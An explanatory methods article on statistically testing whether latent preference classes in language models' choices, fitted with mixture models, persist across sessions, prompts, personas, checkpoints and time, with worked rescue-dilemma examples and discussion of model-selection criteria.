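# Testing whether an AI system's preference classes stay the same across tasks and over time

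## What it means for a preference class to persist

A preference class is a group of choices that share one set of preferences, and it forms one component of a mixture model. A mixture model is a statistical model that assumes the data come from several unlabelled groups and estimates each group's size and preferences from the choices alone. Transport researchers use these models to sort travellers, experimental economists use them to sort the people who play their games, and some researchers now apply them to language models. A class found in one set of answers may or may not appear again a month later, in another kind of decision, under different wording, or after further training. Each measurement is an occasion, and a class persists if it is still there on the next one. "Still there" can mean several things, which a constructed example helps to separate.

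Suppose a language model faces four rescue dilemmas, and in each it can save either one child or two adults. An experimenter gives it the same four dilemmas after each of a hundred different opening prompts, such as one that tells it to act as a nurse's assistant and another that tells it to act as a travel guide. It saves the child in 55% of its four hundred answers. The experimenter then fits a mixture model, which finds two classes of equal size. In every dilemma, the language model saves the child with probability 0.8 in the child-first class and 0.3 in the number-first class.

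The probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 are the class profiles, and the two halves are the class shares. The unit is whatever the analyst assigns to a class, which here is an opening prompt with its four answers. A prompt's class membership is the class it belongs to. The analyst has to infer membership because nobody observes it. A month later, the experimenter repeats the exercise with the same hundred prompts.

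### From utilities to classes

A utility is a number attached to an option, higher the more the chooser prefers it. If choices followed utilities strictly, the same question would always get the same answer. People and language models both vary their answers, so a random utility model adds a random term to each utility and assumes that the chooser takes whichever option has the higher total. When the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing option x over option y is

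$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\frac{e^{\sigma u(x)}}{e^{\sigma u(x)}+e^{\sigma u(y)}}$$

where u(x) and u(y) are the utilities. This is the logit formula. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, use it for students who divide money between themselves and an anonymous partner. The number σ is the scale, which measures how strongly choices follow utility differences. At a scale of zero every choice is a coin toss. With a utility difference of 1, the better option wins 73% of the time at a scale of 1 and 95% of the time at a scale of 3. Unless something fixes the unit of utility, choices reveal only the product of scale and utility difference. That product is about 1.39 in favour of the child in the child-first class, and about 0.85 in favour of the two adults in the number-first class.

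A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It computes a score for every token it could produce next, and a fixed rule, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that when the answer is a single token, this rule is exactly a logit random utility model, so the formula is more than a convenient assumption. The scores serve as the utilities, and the size of the noise is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out or concentrates them.

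However, the equivalence holds only within a single prompt, and the scores may change when the prompt does. Buchanan and Foster had language models choose among investment portfolios, and found that moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another, although the ranking stayed fairly stable. Reasoning can also change the scores, because whatever a model writes before its answer becomes part of the prompt for the final token. Two runs that start with the same prompt can therefore reach the choice with different scores.

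A latent class choice model allows for several sets of utilities. It has two parts, which *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025) sets out for travellers choosing a means of transport. One part gives the probability that a unit belongs to each class, and may let that depend on known facts such as a traveller's age. The other gives the probability of each choice within a class. In the simplest version the first part consists of the class shares and nothing else. The likelihood of unit i's choices is then

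$$L_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_k(y_{it})$$

Here K is the number of classes, πₖ is the share of class k, yᵢₜ is the choice of unit i in dilemma t, and Pₖ is the probability of that choice under the profile of class k. The product is inside the sum, so a single class applies to all of a unit's choices. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the units gives the likelihood of the whole data set, and fitting the model means searching for the shares and profiles that maximize it.

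Suppose that after one opening prompt, the language model saves the child in the first three dilemmas and the adults in the fourth. These choices have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the child-first profile and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0189 under the number-first profile. If the two classes have equal shares, the unit's likelihood is the average of these probabilities, about 0.0607.

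Bayes' rule turns these figures into a posterior membership probability, the probability that the prompt belongs to a class given its choices and the fitted model:

$$\tau_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_t P_k(y_{it})}{\sum_{j}\pi_j\prod_t P_j(y_{it})}$$

The probability that the prompt belongs to the child-first class is 0.0512 / 0.0607, or 84%. *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models* (2025) describes such probabilities as degrees of belief, and they do change with the analyst's beliefs about the class shares. If the child-first class made up only a fifth of the prompts, the same four choices would give 58%. With equal shares, a prompt whose choices split two and two would get 37%.

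An analyst who assigns every prompt to its more likely class will therefore misclassify some of them. The proportion misclassified is the classification error, and it matters once the prompts are classified on a second occasion. In the example, even if no prompt ever changed class, two separate classifications, each based on four new choices per prompt, would disagree on about 22 of the hundred prompts.

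### Three meanings of "stable"

A report that the two classes were stable over the month could mean that the class profiles stayed the same, so that the language model still saves the child with probability 0.8 after one group of prompts and 0.3 after another. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. The report could also mean that the class shares stayed the same, so that each class still covers half the prompts. Or it could mean that each prompt stayed in the same class.

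Researchers have used "stability" for more than one kind of persistence. *Impact of a School-Based Multicomponent Positive Psychology Intervention on Adolescents' Time Attitudes* uses "within-sample stability" to mean finding the same number of profiles at each time point and in each group. *Profiles of gifted students through the eyes of their teachers* measures profile stability as the percentage of students who were in the same profile both times.

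Constant shares say little about membership. In this constructed case the class profiles and the class shares are identical on both occasions, and every single prompt changes class:

| Opening prompts | Class on the first occasion | Class a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | child-first | number-first |
| 51 to 100 | number-first | child-first |
| Share of the child-first class | 50% | 50% |

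The averages alone would show no change, since the language model still saves the child 55% of the time. All hundred prompts can switch classes only because the classes are equal in size. If the classes held 60 and 40 prompts, keeping those sizes constant would require as many prompts to leave each class as enter it, so at most 80 of the hundred could switch. That is still enough to make a prompt's old class a poor guide to its new one. The example also assumes that the classes are identified by their profiles. A mixture model numbers its classes arbitrarily, so an analyst who matched them by number could mistake a renumbering for many prompts switching classes, or the reverse.

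A milder version of the pattern in the table appears in real data from the study of gifted students. That study concerns people, and its profiles were built from teachers' descriptions rather than from choices, but the structure is the same. The number of students in each profile barely differed between the two waves of measurement, yet only 51% of the students were classified in the same profile both times. Some of the other 49% may have been classification errors of the kind worked out above, which the raw percentage cannot separate from real changes.

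If every prompt in a fixed set keeps its class, the shares cannot change, but equal shares do not imply that the classes have the same members. Claims about shares and membership also depend on profiles, because "the share of the child-first class" has no meaning on an occasion when no class puts the child first. Profiles can also drift while the membership holds. Suppose prompts 1 to 50 still formed one group a month later, but the language model now saved the child after them with probability 0.6. One could describe that as the old class in weakened form or as a new class with the old members, and the membership figures would fit either description.

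This is why studies of people usually test the claims in a fixed order. *Gendered difference in motivational profiles, achievement, and STEM aspiration*, a study of schoolchildren, first checks whether the number of profiles is the same at both times, then whether their shapes, the spread within each profile, and their relative sizes are the same, in that order. It examines which pupils changed profile only after those checks. Bruhin and colleagues likewise use one set of statistical tests for their types' preferences and shares, and then look separately at how each person's classification changed between sessions.

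Latent transition analysis, the standard model for repeated measurements, has a separate set of parameters for each claim. As Yu, Karvonen-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) present it in *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Symptomatology Scale Responses and Fall Outcomes*, one set describes the profiles, another gives the share of members in each class at the start, and a transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving from each class to each other class. Yu and colleagues assume that the profiles stay constant over time, so that a class means the same thing at every visit. An analyst who makes this assumption can use the model to learn how members move between classes, but not as evidence that the profiles persisted.

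### Why the question arises for AI systems

There are two main explanations for why a language model gives different answers to the same dilemma. It may have a single utility function, with noise causing the variation, or its answers may come from several orderings of the options, each coherent by itself.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, take the single-utility approach. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted one random utility model to each language model's choices, with normally distributed rather than logit noise. Larger language models fitted better. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a language model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, obtained similar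 fits with seven newer language models. Across four kinds of outcome, a single ranking predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. This is strong evidence for one dominant ordering in choices of this form, but there could still be a minority class that agrees with the dominant one on most pairs.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give a theoretical version of the view that a language model contains several agents. They treat a neural network as a collection of subagents, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) give an empirical version in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They fitted mixtures to seven language models and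 speak of a "parliament of thoughts", but they mean only that the choices look as if several orderings had produced them.

Whether a mixture model can detect subagents depends on how they combine. Lee and colleagues compare two rules. Linear pooling averages the subagents' probabilities, as a mixture model does. Lee and colleagues liken it to a random dictatorship, in which one subagent, picked with a probability equal to its weight, decides alone. Logarithmic pooling bases the decision on the weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. Lee and colleagues prefer this rule because they proved that linear pooling can never benefit one subagent without harming another. But a weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function. If subagents combined this way with fixed weights, every answer would follow the same logit formula, and a mixture model would find one class however many subagents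 there were. Counting classes is therefore informative about subagents only if they take turns deciding.

Finding two classes in one data set is also weak support for two agents. A mixture model set to fit two classes will return two, and adding a class never lowers the best likelihood the model can reach. The extra class may reflect a peculiarity of these four dilemmas or these hundred prompts.

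In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise the corresponding objection to single utility functions, that fitting one to a fixed set of choices is easy and the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 statements. As an outcome improves, a coherent chooser should pick it at least as often. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, met that standard across all seven versions for 41.3% of outcome-statement pairs without written reasoning and 58.6% with it. The standard is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, and the test does not show whether the reversals came from noise or from a second ordering.

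A preference model that fits an AI system's choices well in one task can also fail to predict its behavior in another. Zhou and Ackerman told language models that the best essay, translation or other text would earn funding for some outcome. Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model had ranked high over work done for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply telling the models to try hard produced a win rate of 76.8%, so they were able to do better work.

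Repeating the test could provide evidence against either account. If there is one noisy utility function and the extra class was an accident of the first data set, no class with the same profile should reappear when the experimenter draws new dilemmas or rewords the old ones. If there are several preference orderings, their profiles should reappear. Even so, this would not prove that there are several agents. For example, if fifty of the opening prompts happen to mention children, a class that puts children first will reappear whenever the experimenter reuses those prompts, and a single utility function that responds to the prompt explains this equally well.

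The several-orderings account is compatible with a good deal of movement between classes, because subagents that take turns at random could put the same prompt in the child-first class today and the number-first class tomorrow. But someone who has tested one prompt and means to rely on it needs that prompt's membership to stay the same. If it can change, the test result is little guide to what the language model will choose next time, even if profiles and shares stay constant.

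## Choosing the unit that belongs to a class

Psychologists measure stability in people by retesting the same individuals. There is no equivalent of a returning participant when a language model is sampled in a fresh context, because only the model's weights and any text the experimenter supplies again carry over between measurements. The rescue-dilemma example used opening prompts as its units, but the unit could also be a single response, a session, a persona or a checkpoint.

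*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) treats the model itself as the respondent. The models' scores on repeated personality tests fluctuated a great deal and lacked the stability that people show. But a model could produce that result even if each session had a steady personality, as long as personalities differed between sessions. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that users are talking to something smaller, a virtual entity bound to one conversation thread, and not to the abstract model or the hardware. Experimenters can leave that question open and choose the unit based on what they need to predict, which might be the next answer in a conversation, the next conversation under the same prompt, or the next version of the model.

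### A single response

The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues draws a class separately for each pairwise comparison, so its unit is a single response. A response happens only once, so it cannot change class. An experimenter who collects fresh-context responses on two occasions can compare class profiles and class shares, but cannot follow individual members from one occasion to the next.

Single responses also cannot show how long a class lasts. Take a constructed example with two equal classes, which choose option A over option B with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The chance that any one choice is A is

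$$P(A)=0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1=0.5$$

This 50% figure is the same whether the model keeps one class for a whole session or draws a new one for every choice. A single class that chose at random would also produce it. Collecting more single choices measures the 50% more precisely but cannot show which of these is happening.

Two choices from the same session do carry information. If the class lasts through the session, both choices come from the same profile, and they agree when both are A or both are B:

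$$P(\text{agree}\mid\text{class held})=0.5\,(0.9^2+0.1^2)+0.5\,(0.1^2+0.9^2)=0.82$$

If the model redraws the class for each choice, the two choices are independent and each is A half the time:

$$P(\text{agree}\mid\text{class redrawn})=0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$$

Half the pairs happen to come from the same class and agree 82% of the time, while the other half come from different classes and agree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), which averages to 50%.

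In intermediate cases, where the class switches from one choice to the next with probability s, the two choices agree with probability 0.82 − 0.64s. Switching a quarter of the time therefore gives 66% agreement, but so do classes that never switch and have weaker profiles, 0.78 and 0.22. A third choice separates these explanations. The first and third choices still agree 66% of the time if classes never switch, but only 58% of the time if they do.

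The amount of data needed depends on how far apart the profiles are. A hundred sessions are easily enough to distinguish 82% from 50%, because the standard error is at most five percentage points. Profiles of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce only 52% agreement even if every session kept its class, and separating 52% from 50% by two standard errors would take about 2,500 sessions.

### A session

If the unit is a session, a change of class means that a conversation starts with child-first choices and later has number-first choices. Testing for this requires several choices from each of many sessions, all with the same opening text. Existing questionnaire data often don't meet this requirement because, as *CAPE* (2025) points out, most personality studies of language models ask each question without the earlier conversation.

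In a standard language model with fixed weights, the text so far determines the model's internal state (Shkolnikov, 2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*). Two sessions with identical text are therefore in the same state, and a session cannot have a class of its own until sampling has made its text different.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object. The chatbot never settles on one. Each answer rules out some of the possible objects, and the chatbot comes up with a particular object only when it has to name one. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this by telling 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asking in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If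 a model held a number in every run, its probabilities of "yes" would add up to 1. For eleven models, they added up to 0.05 or less. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, but its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and zero with thirty, so it was probably not holding a number either.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such games by copying the conversation after each turn, asking the copy which of ten items the model had secretly picked, and then continuing the original. The reported item changed at least once in nearly every dialogue. For GPT-4o, it changed in 43% of turns when the items were numbers. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a drifting goal. Shkolnikov offers a better explanation, that the models had no goal in the first place. In experiments with two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the reported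 choice changed in the same way when the models had only been told to choose secretly. The drift almost disappeared when the text stated which item was the secret choice. When an item was picked by sampling and the answer stayed in the conversation, later answers matched it in about 99% of branches.

A session therefore holds a preference class only in the sense that its text makes one profile's choices more likely. In the constructed example, a session whose first choice was A chooses A next with probability 0.82, and after two As with probability 0.89. A model that started with no class and followed these probabilities would produce the same distribution of choices as one that drew a class at the start and kept it, so nobody could tell the two apart from their choices, and predictions of the next choice would be the same for both.

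However, stating something in the text does not guarantee that a model will answer consistently with it. In a longer game, Huang, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. Even when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it did so in 145. Many of the contradictions must therefore have been mistakes, and when a session appears to change class, the model might also just be making mistakes.

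### Copying earlier answers

High agreement within a session can come from repetition instead of preference. Suppose a model has only one class and no preference between A and B, but repeats its previous answer 64% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Two consecutive choices then agree with probability 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82, the same figure that two lasting classes produced. Comparing the first choice with the third would reveal this habit, since their agreement would fall to 70%, but would miss a model that repeated its first answer rather than its most recent one.

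A model's earlier answers affect its later ones, and the effect can go in either direction. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "yes" or a "no" as the model's own answer to one question and measured how this shifted its answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. Only the inserted word differed, so it must have caused the shift. Across 22 models, the share of question pairs in which the second answer moved towards the first ranged from 12% to 100%. In one model, this share rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

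Models can also avoid repeating their earlier answers. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to the same questions in 30 fresh contexts and over 30 turns of one conversation. When the question called for a random pick, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer 77% of the time in fresh contexts but 29% in conversation. When the question asked for a preference, the figure fell from 89% to 68%. A tendency to vary answers lowers agreement, so 50% agreement does not prove that the model redraws its class for every choice.

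One control is to hide the earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B for the latitude of a city and then let it reconsider, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the original and 32.5% of the time when they replaced the original with "xx". To test whether the model was blindly copying, they also showed it a wrong answer as its own in an easy task about even numbers. It abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so its final answer still depended on the question. Copying may well be stronger on preference questions, which have no correct answer to check against.

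Hiding a model's earlier answers stops it from copying them, but if sessions differ only in those answers, hiding them also makes the texts identical and erases any preference class. The control is informative only when something else in the session could carry the class, such as a paragraph the model wrote before choosing. The experimenter can then keep the paragraph and either blank out the answer or replace it with its opposite. If the next choice still fits the paragraph, something other than the answer is carrying the preference.

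Changing the topic between choices also helps, though Armstrong shows that a new question about the same subject is not enough. The labels should change with the subject, so that the child-first option is sometimes A and sometimes B, or sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". A model that merely repeats a word will then look child-first only half the time. With open weights, an experimenter can also suppress the effect inside the model. Armstrong removed a single direction from the models' internal activations, which eliminated at least 83% of the pull between answers. In some models this also changed answers to questions asked alone, so the experimenter would need to check the class profiles afterwards.

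### A fixed prefix

Branching is the cleanest way to rule out copying. The experimenter saves all the text up to some point, called the prefix, and samples many continuations from it separately, so each continuation contains one new choice and no answers from the others. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) gives a small example from a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the same history and asked each time whether the object was relatively small, the model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice.

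When the unit is a prefix, a change of class means that the same text now leads to choices with a different profile. This cannot happen if the weights and settings are unchanged, apart from small numerical differences between computers, because the text determines the choice probabilities. If a prompt seems to change class from one month to the next, probably either the company that runs the model has altered the model or the prompt was producing both kinds of session all along. An experimenter who runs only one session per prompt each time cannot tell which. Retesting a prefix is more interesting with new dilemmas or a new wording.

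Several prefixes, with several sessions from each, show what the class depends on. In the constructed example, and without copying, choices agree at these rates:

| What the class depends on | Two choices in one session | One choice from each of two sessions with the same prefix | One choice from each of two sessions with different prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the model redraws it for each choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
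| The session | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| The prefix | 82% | 82% | 50% |

Branching can also show when a session acquires its class. The experimenter has the model write freely several times from the same opening, saves each text, and samples several separate choices from each. If choices from the same text agree 82% of the time and choices from different texts agree 50% of the time, the session acquired its class during the free writing.

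The branching point should come before the model starts to reason about the dilemma. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's yes-or-no answer usually settles before it appears in the text. Branches that start partway through the reasoning may therefore share a decision the model has already made, in which case they would agree regardless of the class structure.

### A persona or system prompt

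A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, and it often assigns a persona. If the unit is a persona, its class changes when a model given that persona makes child-first choices in one conversation and number-first choices in another, or switches between them within a conversation. Testing this requires several personas, several conversations for each, and choices at more than one turn. It also requires more than one wording of each persona, because with a single wording the unit is that exact prompt text rather than the persona.

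Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, come closest to this design, though they measured symptoms rather than preferences. They told seven language models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and held conversations of 18 turns. On a 36-point scale, the high-symptom personas' self-reported scores barely changed, from 28.2 at turn 6 to 28.4 at turn 18. Other language models rated the symptoms visible in the conversation, and those ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. Part of the fall could come from the topic drifting or from raters judging longer texts differently, but a persona's description of itself is still a poor substitute for its choices.

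They also split up the variation in the self-reports. The assigned persona accounted for 90.8%, differences between conversations for 5.5%, and unexplained variation for 2.6%. The 5.5% would include any lasting differences between sessions, but it may overstate them. The statistical model had no term for language models playing the same character differently, so it would count those differences as differences between conversations. In the single-turn experiment, the average score for the moderate persona ranged from 15.7 to 22.1 across models. Without a persona, some models were much more consistent than others. Over 50 runs, the standard deviation of the scores was 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so session classes could account for far less variation in Claude.

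Self-reports are not always stable either. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found that 30% of the combinations of questionnaire item and test condition gave the same score in all 50 separate runs, but overall scores rose over nine exchanges of neutral conversation in four of five models. Agreement between fresh conversations is therefore weak evidence that scores will stay the same within one.

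The topic of a conversation may also change a model's persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models' internal activations stayed close to the usual assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play the same characters after conversations on different topics and compared how the characters ranked on each value. All the models, which are now old, were less stable than people. An experimenter who changes the topic to prevent copying may therefore change the persona too, and should include conversations that change the topic but contain no earlier choice.

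Finally, the persona must be in the same part of the model's input each time. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a fault in agent software that removed a persona from the system level but left it in the conversation history. Models are trained to treat instructions at these two levels differently, so a resumed session with this fault does not retest the same unit.

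### A checkpoint

A checkpoint changes class if further training moves the model's overall choices from one profile to another. Each checkpoint counts as one unit, however many answers it gives, so estimating class shares would take many checkpoints, ideally from several training runs. The choices should cover many prompts, because otherwise a change may be limited to the prompts tested.

Whole models differ in their preferences. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked language models for the probability that a described traveller would fly to each of 300 airports. They repeated each prompt in up to 20 independent calls, and the most likely destinations soon stopped changing. Answers differed more between Llama models of different sizes than between different prompts given to the same model. However, these were separate models, not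 successive checkpoints of one model. Each call also asked for a complete set of probabilities, which could be an average over several preference classes that hides the individual classes.

The same problem arises for any checkpoint treated as a single unit. If half its sessions are child-first and half are number-first, the checkpoint looks like one undecided model. Linking the same prompts or personas between checkpoints avoids this and can show whether training changed the class of only some of them. The table lists the design each unit requires and the strongest conclusion a positive result can support.

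| Unit | Design | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | Many fresh-context choices on each occasion | The class profiles and class shares are the same as before |
| Session | Several choices per session, in many sessions with the same opening, with controls for copying | A class lasts from one choice to the next within a conversation |
| Fixed prefix | Many separate branches from each of several saved texts, with new dilemmas on the second occasion | A given text leads to the same class in new choices |
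| Persona or system prompt | Several wordings of each persona, several conversations for each, and choices at different turns | A persona keeps its class across conversations and as they grow longer |
| Checkpoint | The same broad set of prompts at many checkpoints | Further training leaves the model's overall profile in the same class |

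## Fitting and counting the classes on one occasion

After the experimenter chooses a unit and collects its choices, the analyst must estimate the class profiles and shares and decide how many classes there are. Retests are compared with these first estimates, so errors in them can later be mistaken for change.

### Estimating profiles and shares

The problem is circular. If the analyst knew which opening prompts belonged to the child-first class, its profile would simply be the proportion of their answers that saved the child. If the analyst knew the profiles and shares, Bayes' rule would give each prompt's membership probabilities. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, use it to sort rankings of AI-written answers by the preferences behind them. The first step computes the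 posterior membership probability τᵢₖ of every unit from the current estimates. The second step sets each class share to the average of these probabilities over the n units,

$$\pi_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_{ik}$$

and re-estimates each profile from all the units, with unit i counting in proportion to τᵢₖ. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

In this example, the hundred opening prompts again have four rescue dilemmas each, and the system's choices match the true profiles of 0.8 and 0.3 exactly. The analyst starts by guessing profiles of 0.6 and 0.4 with equal shares. A prompt under which the system saved the child three times out of four then gets a 69% probability of being child-first. After one round, the profiles are 0.69 and 0.39, and the child-first share is 53%. Further rounds bring the profiles to 0.8 and 0.3 and the share to 50%.

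The EM algorithm can fail if its starting guess is bad. If both classes start with the same profile and equal shares, every prompt belongs equally to both, and the algorithm gets stuck with both profiles at 0.55. Other bad starts are harder to recognize. Dhawan, Mao and Pananjady (2023), in *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences*, simulated two classes with exactly opposite utilities for 50 items. EM recovered the utilities from 1,000 comparisons when it started close to the true values, but generally not when it started from random ones, even though the data were noisy measurements of utility differences, which carry more information than bare choices. Because the starting guess matters so much, analysts run EM from many random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. That solution is more trustworthy if several starts lead to it than if only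 one does.

### Choosing the number of classes

Since an extra class never lowers the best likelihood, analysts need a way to penalize extra classes. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for every parameter:

$$\text{BIC}(K)=-2\,\ell(K)+d_K\ln N$$

Here ℓ(K) is the highest log-likelihood with K classes, d_K is the number of parameters and N is the number of units. The analyst chooses the K with the lowest BIC. In the rescue example, one class needs one parameter and two classes need three (two profiles and the share of units in one class). The second class raises the log-likelihood by 15.3, which lowers BIC by 30.6, and the two extra parameters raise it by 9.2, so BIC is 21.4 lower with two classes. With only twenty prompts, the better fit would lower BIC by 6.1 and the extra parameters would raise it by 6.0, so the two models would be practically tied.

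BIC can also favour a class that corresponds to no real group. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) fits normal distributions to data on eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which form two obvious clusters. BIC is lowest for three distributions, apparently because one cluster is not quite normal and the third distribution compensates for this. In preference data, a class could likewise appear because the logit formula is slightly wrong.

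The normalized entropy criterion (NEC) takes account of how clearly the choices sort the units into classes. Bruhin and colleagues, who judged BIC unreliable for mixtures, used it on their students. It divides the total ambiguity of the classification, called the entropy, by the improvement in fit over a single class:

$$\text{NEC}(K)=\frac{E(K)}{\ell(K)-\ell(1)},\qquad E(K)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_{ik}\ln\tau_{ik}$$

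The entropy is zero if every unit belongs to one class with certainty, and it is largest when every unit is equally likely to belong to any class. Lower values of NEC are better. NEC is undefined for one class. *A comparison of some criteria for states selection* (2012) gives the usual convention of setting it to 1 in that case, so the analyst accepts more than one class only if NEC falls below 1.

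In the rescue example the entropy is 31.6 and the improvement in fit is 15.3, so NEC is 2.1. By this criterion there is only one class, although two classes produced the data. With eight dilemmas per prompt instead of four, the entropy would fall to 15.5, the improvement would grow to 52.2, and NEC would be 0.30. NEC is a poor test of whether classes exist when each unit makes few choices, but it is useful for detecting when memberships are too uncertain to follow over time.

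Bruhin and colleagues compared two, three and four types among 160 students, and NEC was lowest for three in both sessions. To judge whether one type was enough, they looked for behavior that a single type could not explain, rather than relying on the convention for one class. Their single-type estimates described someone who values other people's payoffs, yet up to 20% of students paid to reduce those payoffs. They also used stability over time as a guide to the number of types.

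A Bayesian analyst can avoid fitting each number of classes separately by using a Dirichlet process prior. It works like breaking a stick of length 1. The first class gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on:

$$\pi_k=v_k\prod_{h<k}(1-v_h),\qquad v_k\sim\text{Beta}(1,\gamma)$$

The average fraction is 1/(1+γ). With γ = 0.5, the first class gets two thirds of the stick on average and the second gets two ninths. A small γ therefore favours a few large classes, and the remaining classes can have shares near zero after fitting to the data.

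This is convenient, but it does not reliably find the true number of classes. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, applied such a model to data from a single normal distribution. As the data grew, the posterior probability of a single cluster went to zero. Their *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) proves that the method also fails for essentially all families of discrete distributions. The surplus clusters tend to be small. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) reports that estimating γ instead of fixing it can solve the problem.

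That cure assumes the formula for each class is right. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the formula is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of classes goes to zero as the data grow, even in a mixture with a finite number of classes. No simple formula describes a language model's choices exactly, so a large enough data set may always seem to require another class.

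### Seven language models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues applied a mixture of this kind to seven open-weight language models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of items in four tasks. In the two tasks with correct answers, they judged which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people answered such dilemmas, so the study could also include human choices.

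Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. Chawla and colleagues gave the models every pair in both orders and under four prompts, which used two wordings of the question, each with and without an assigned role (such as professional comedian). They sampled several answers in each of these eight conditions.

They first tested whether a single ordering with noise could explain the choices. Suppose a model usually chooses i over j and j over k. If every item has the same kind of noise, the model should choose i over k at least as often as in the more one-sided of those two comparisons:

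$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})$$

This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. GPT-OSS 20B broke it badly in one case. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Some violations will occur by chance in any finite sample, so Chawla and colleagues compared the average shortfall over triples of items with that in 1,000 simulated data sets. In the simulations, the probability of choosing one item over another depended only on the gap between their overall win rates. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. It remained significant within every combination of prompt and order, so it did not arise from pooling different wordings. The gap in win rates only approximates the gap in utilities, and does so best when utilities are close together, so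 the test may be less accurate for models with very strong preferences.

They then fitted what they call a noise-augmented mixture Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry is the logit formula applied to pairs, with the scale absorbed into the utilities. Within component k, the probability of choosing i over j is

$$P_k(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{u_k(i)}}{e^{u_k(i)}+e^{u_k(j)}}$$

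where αₖ is the probability that the model ignores its preferences and tosses a coin. Chawla and colleagues added this term because language models sometimes say that they are picking at random. The overall probability is the average of these probabilities over the components, weighted by their shares. The fit allowed at most five components, with a Dirichlet process prior on the shares. Instead of EM, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability.

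To summarize the shares they used an effective component count:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_k\pi_k\ln\pi_k\right)$$

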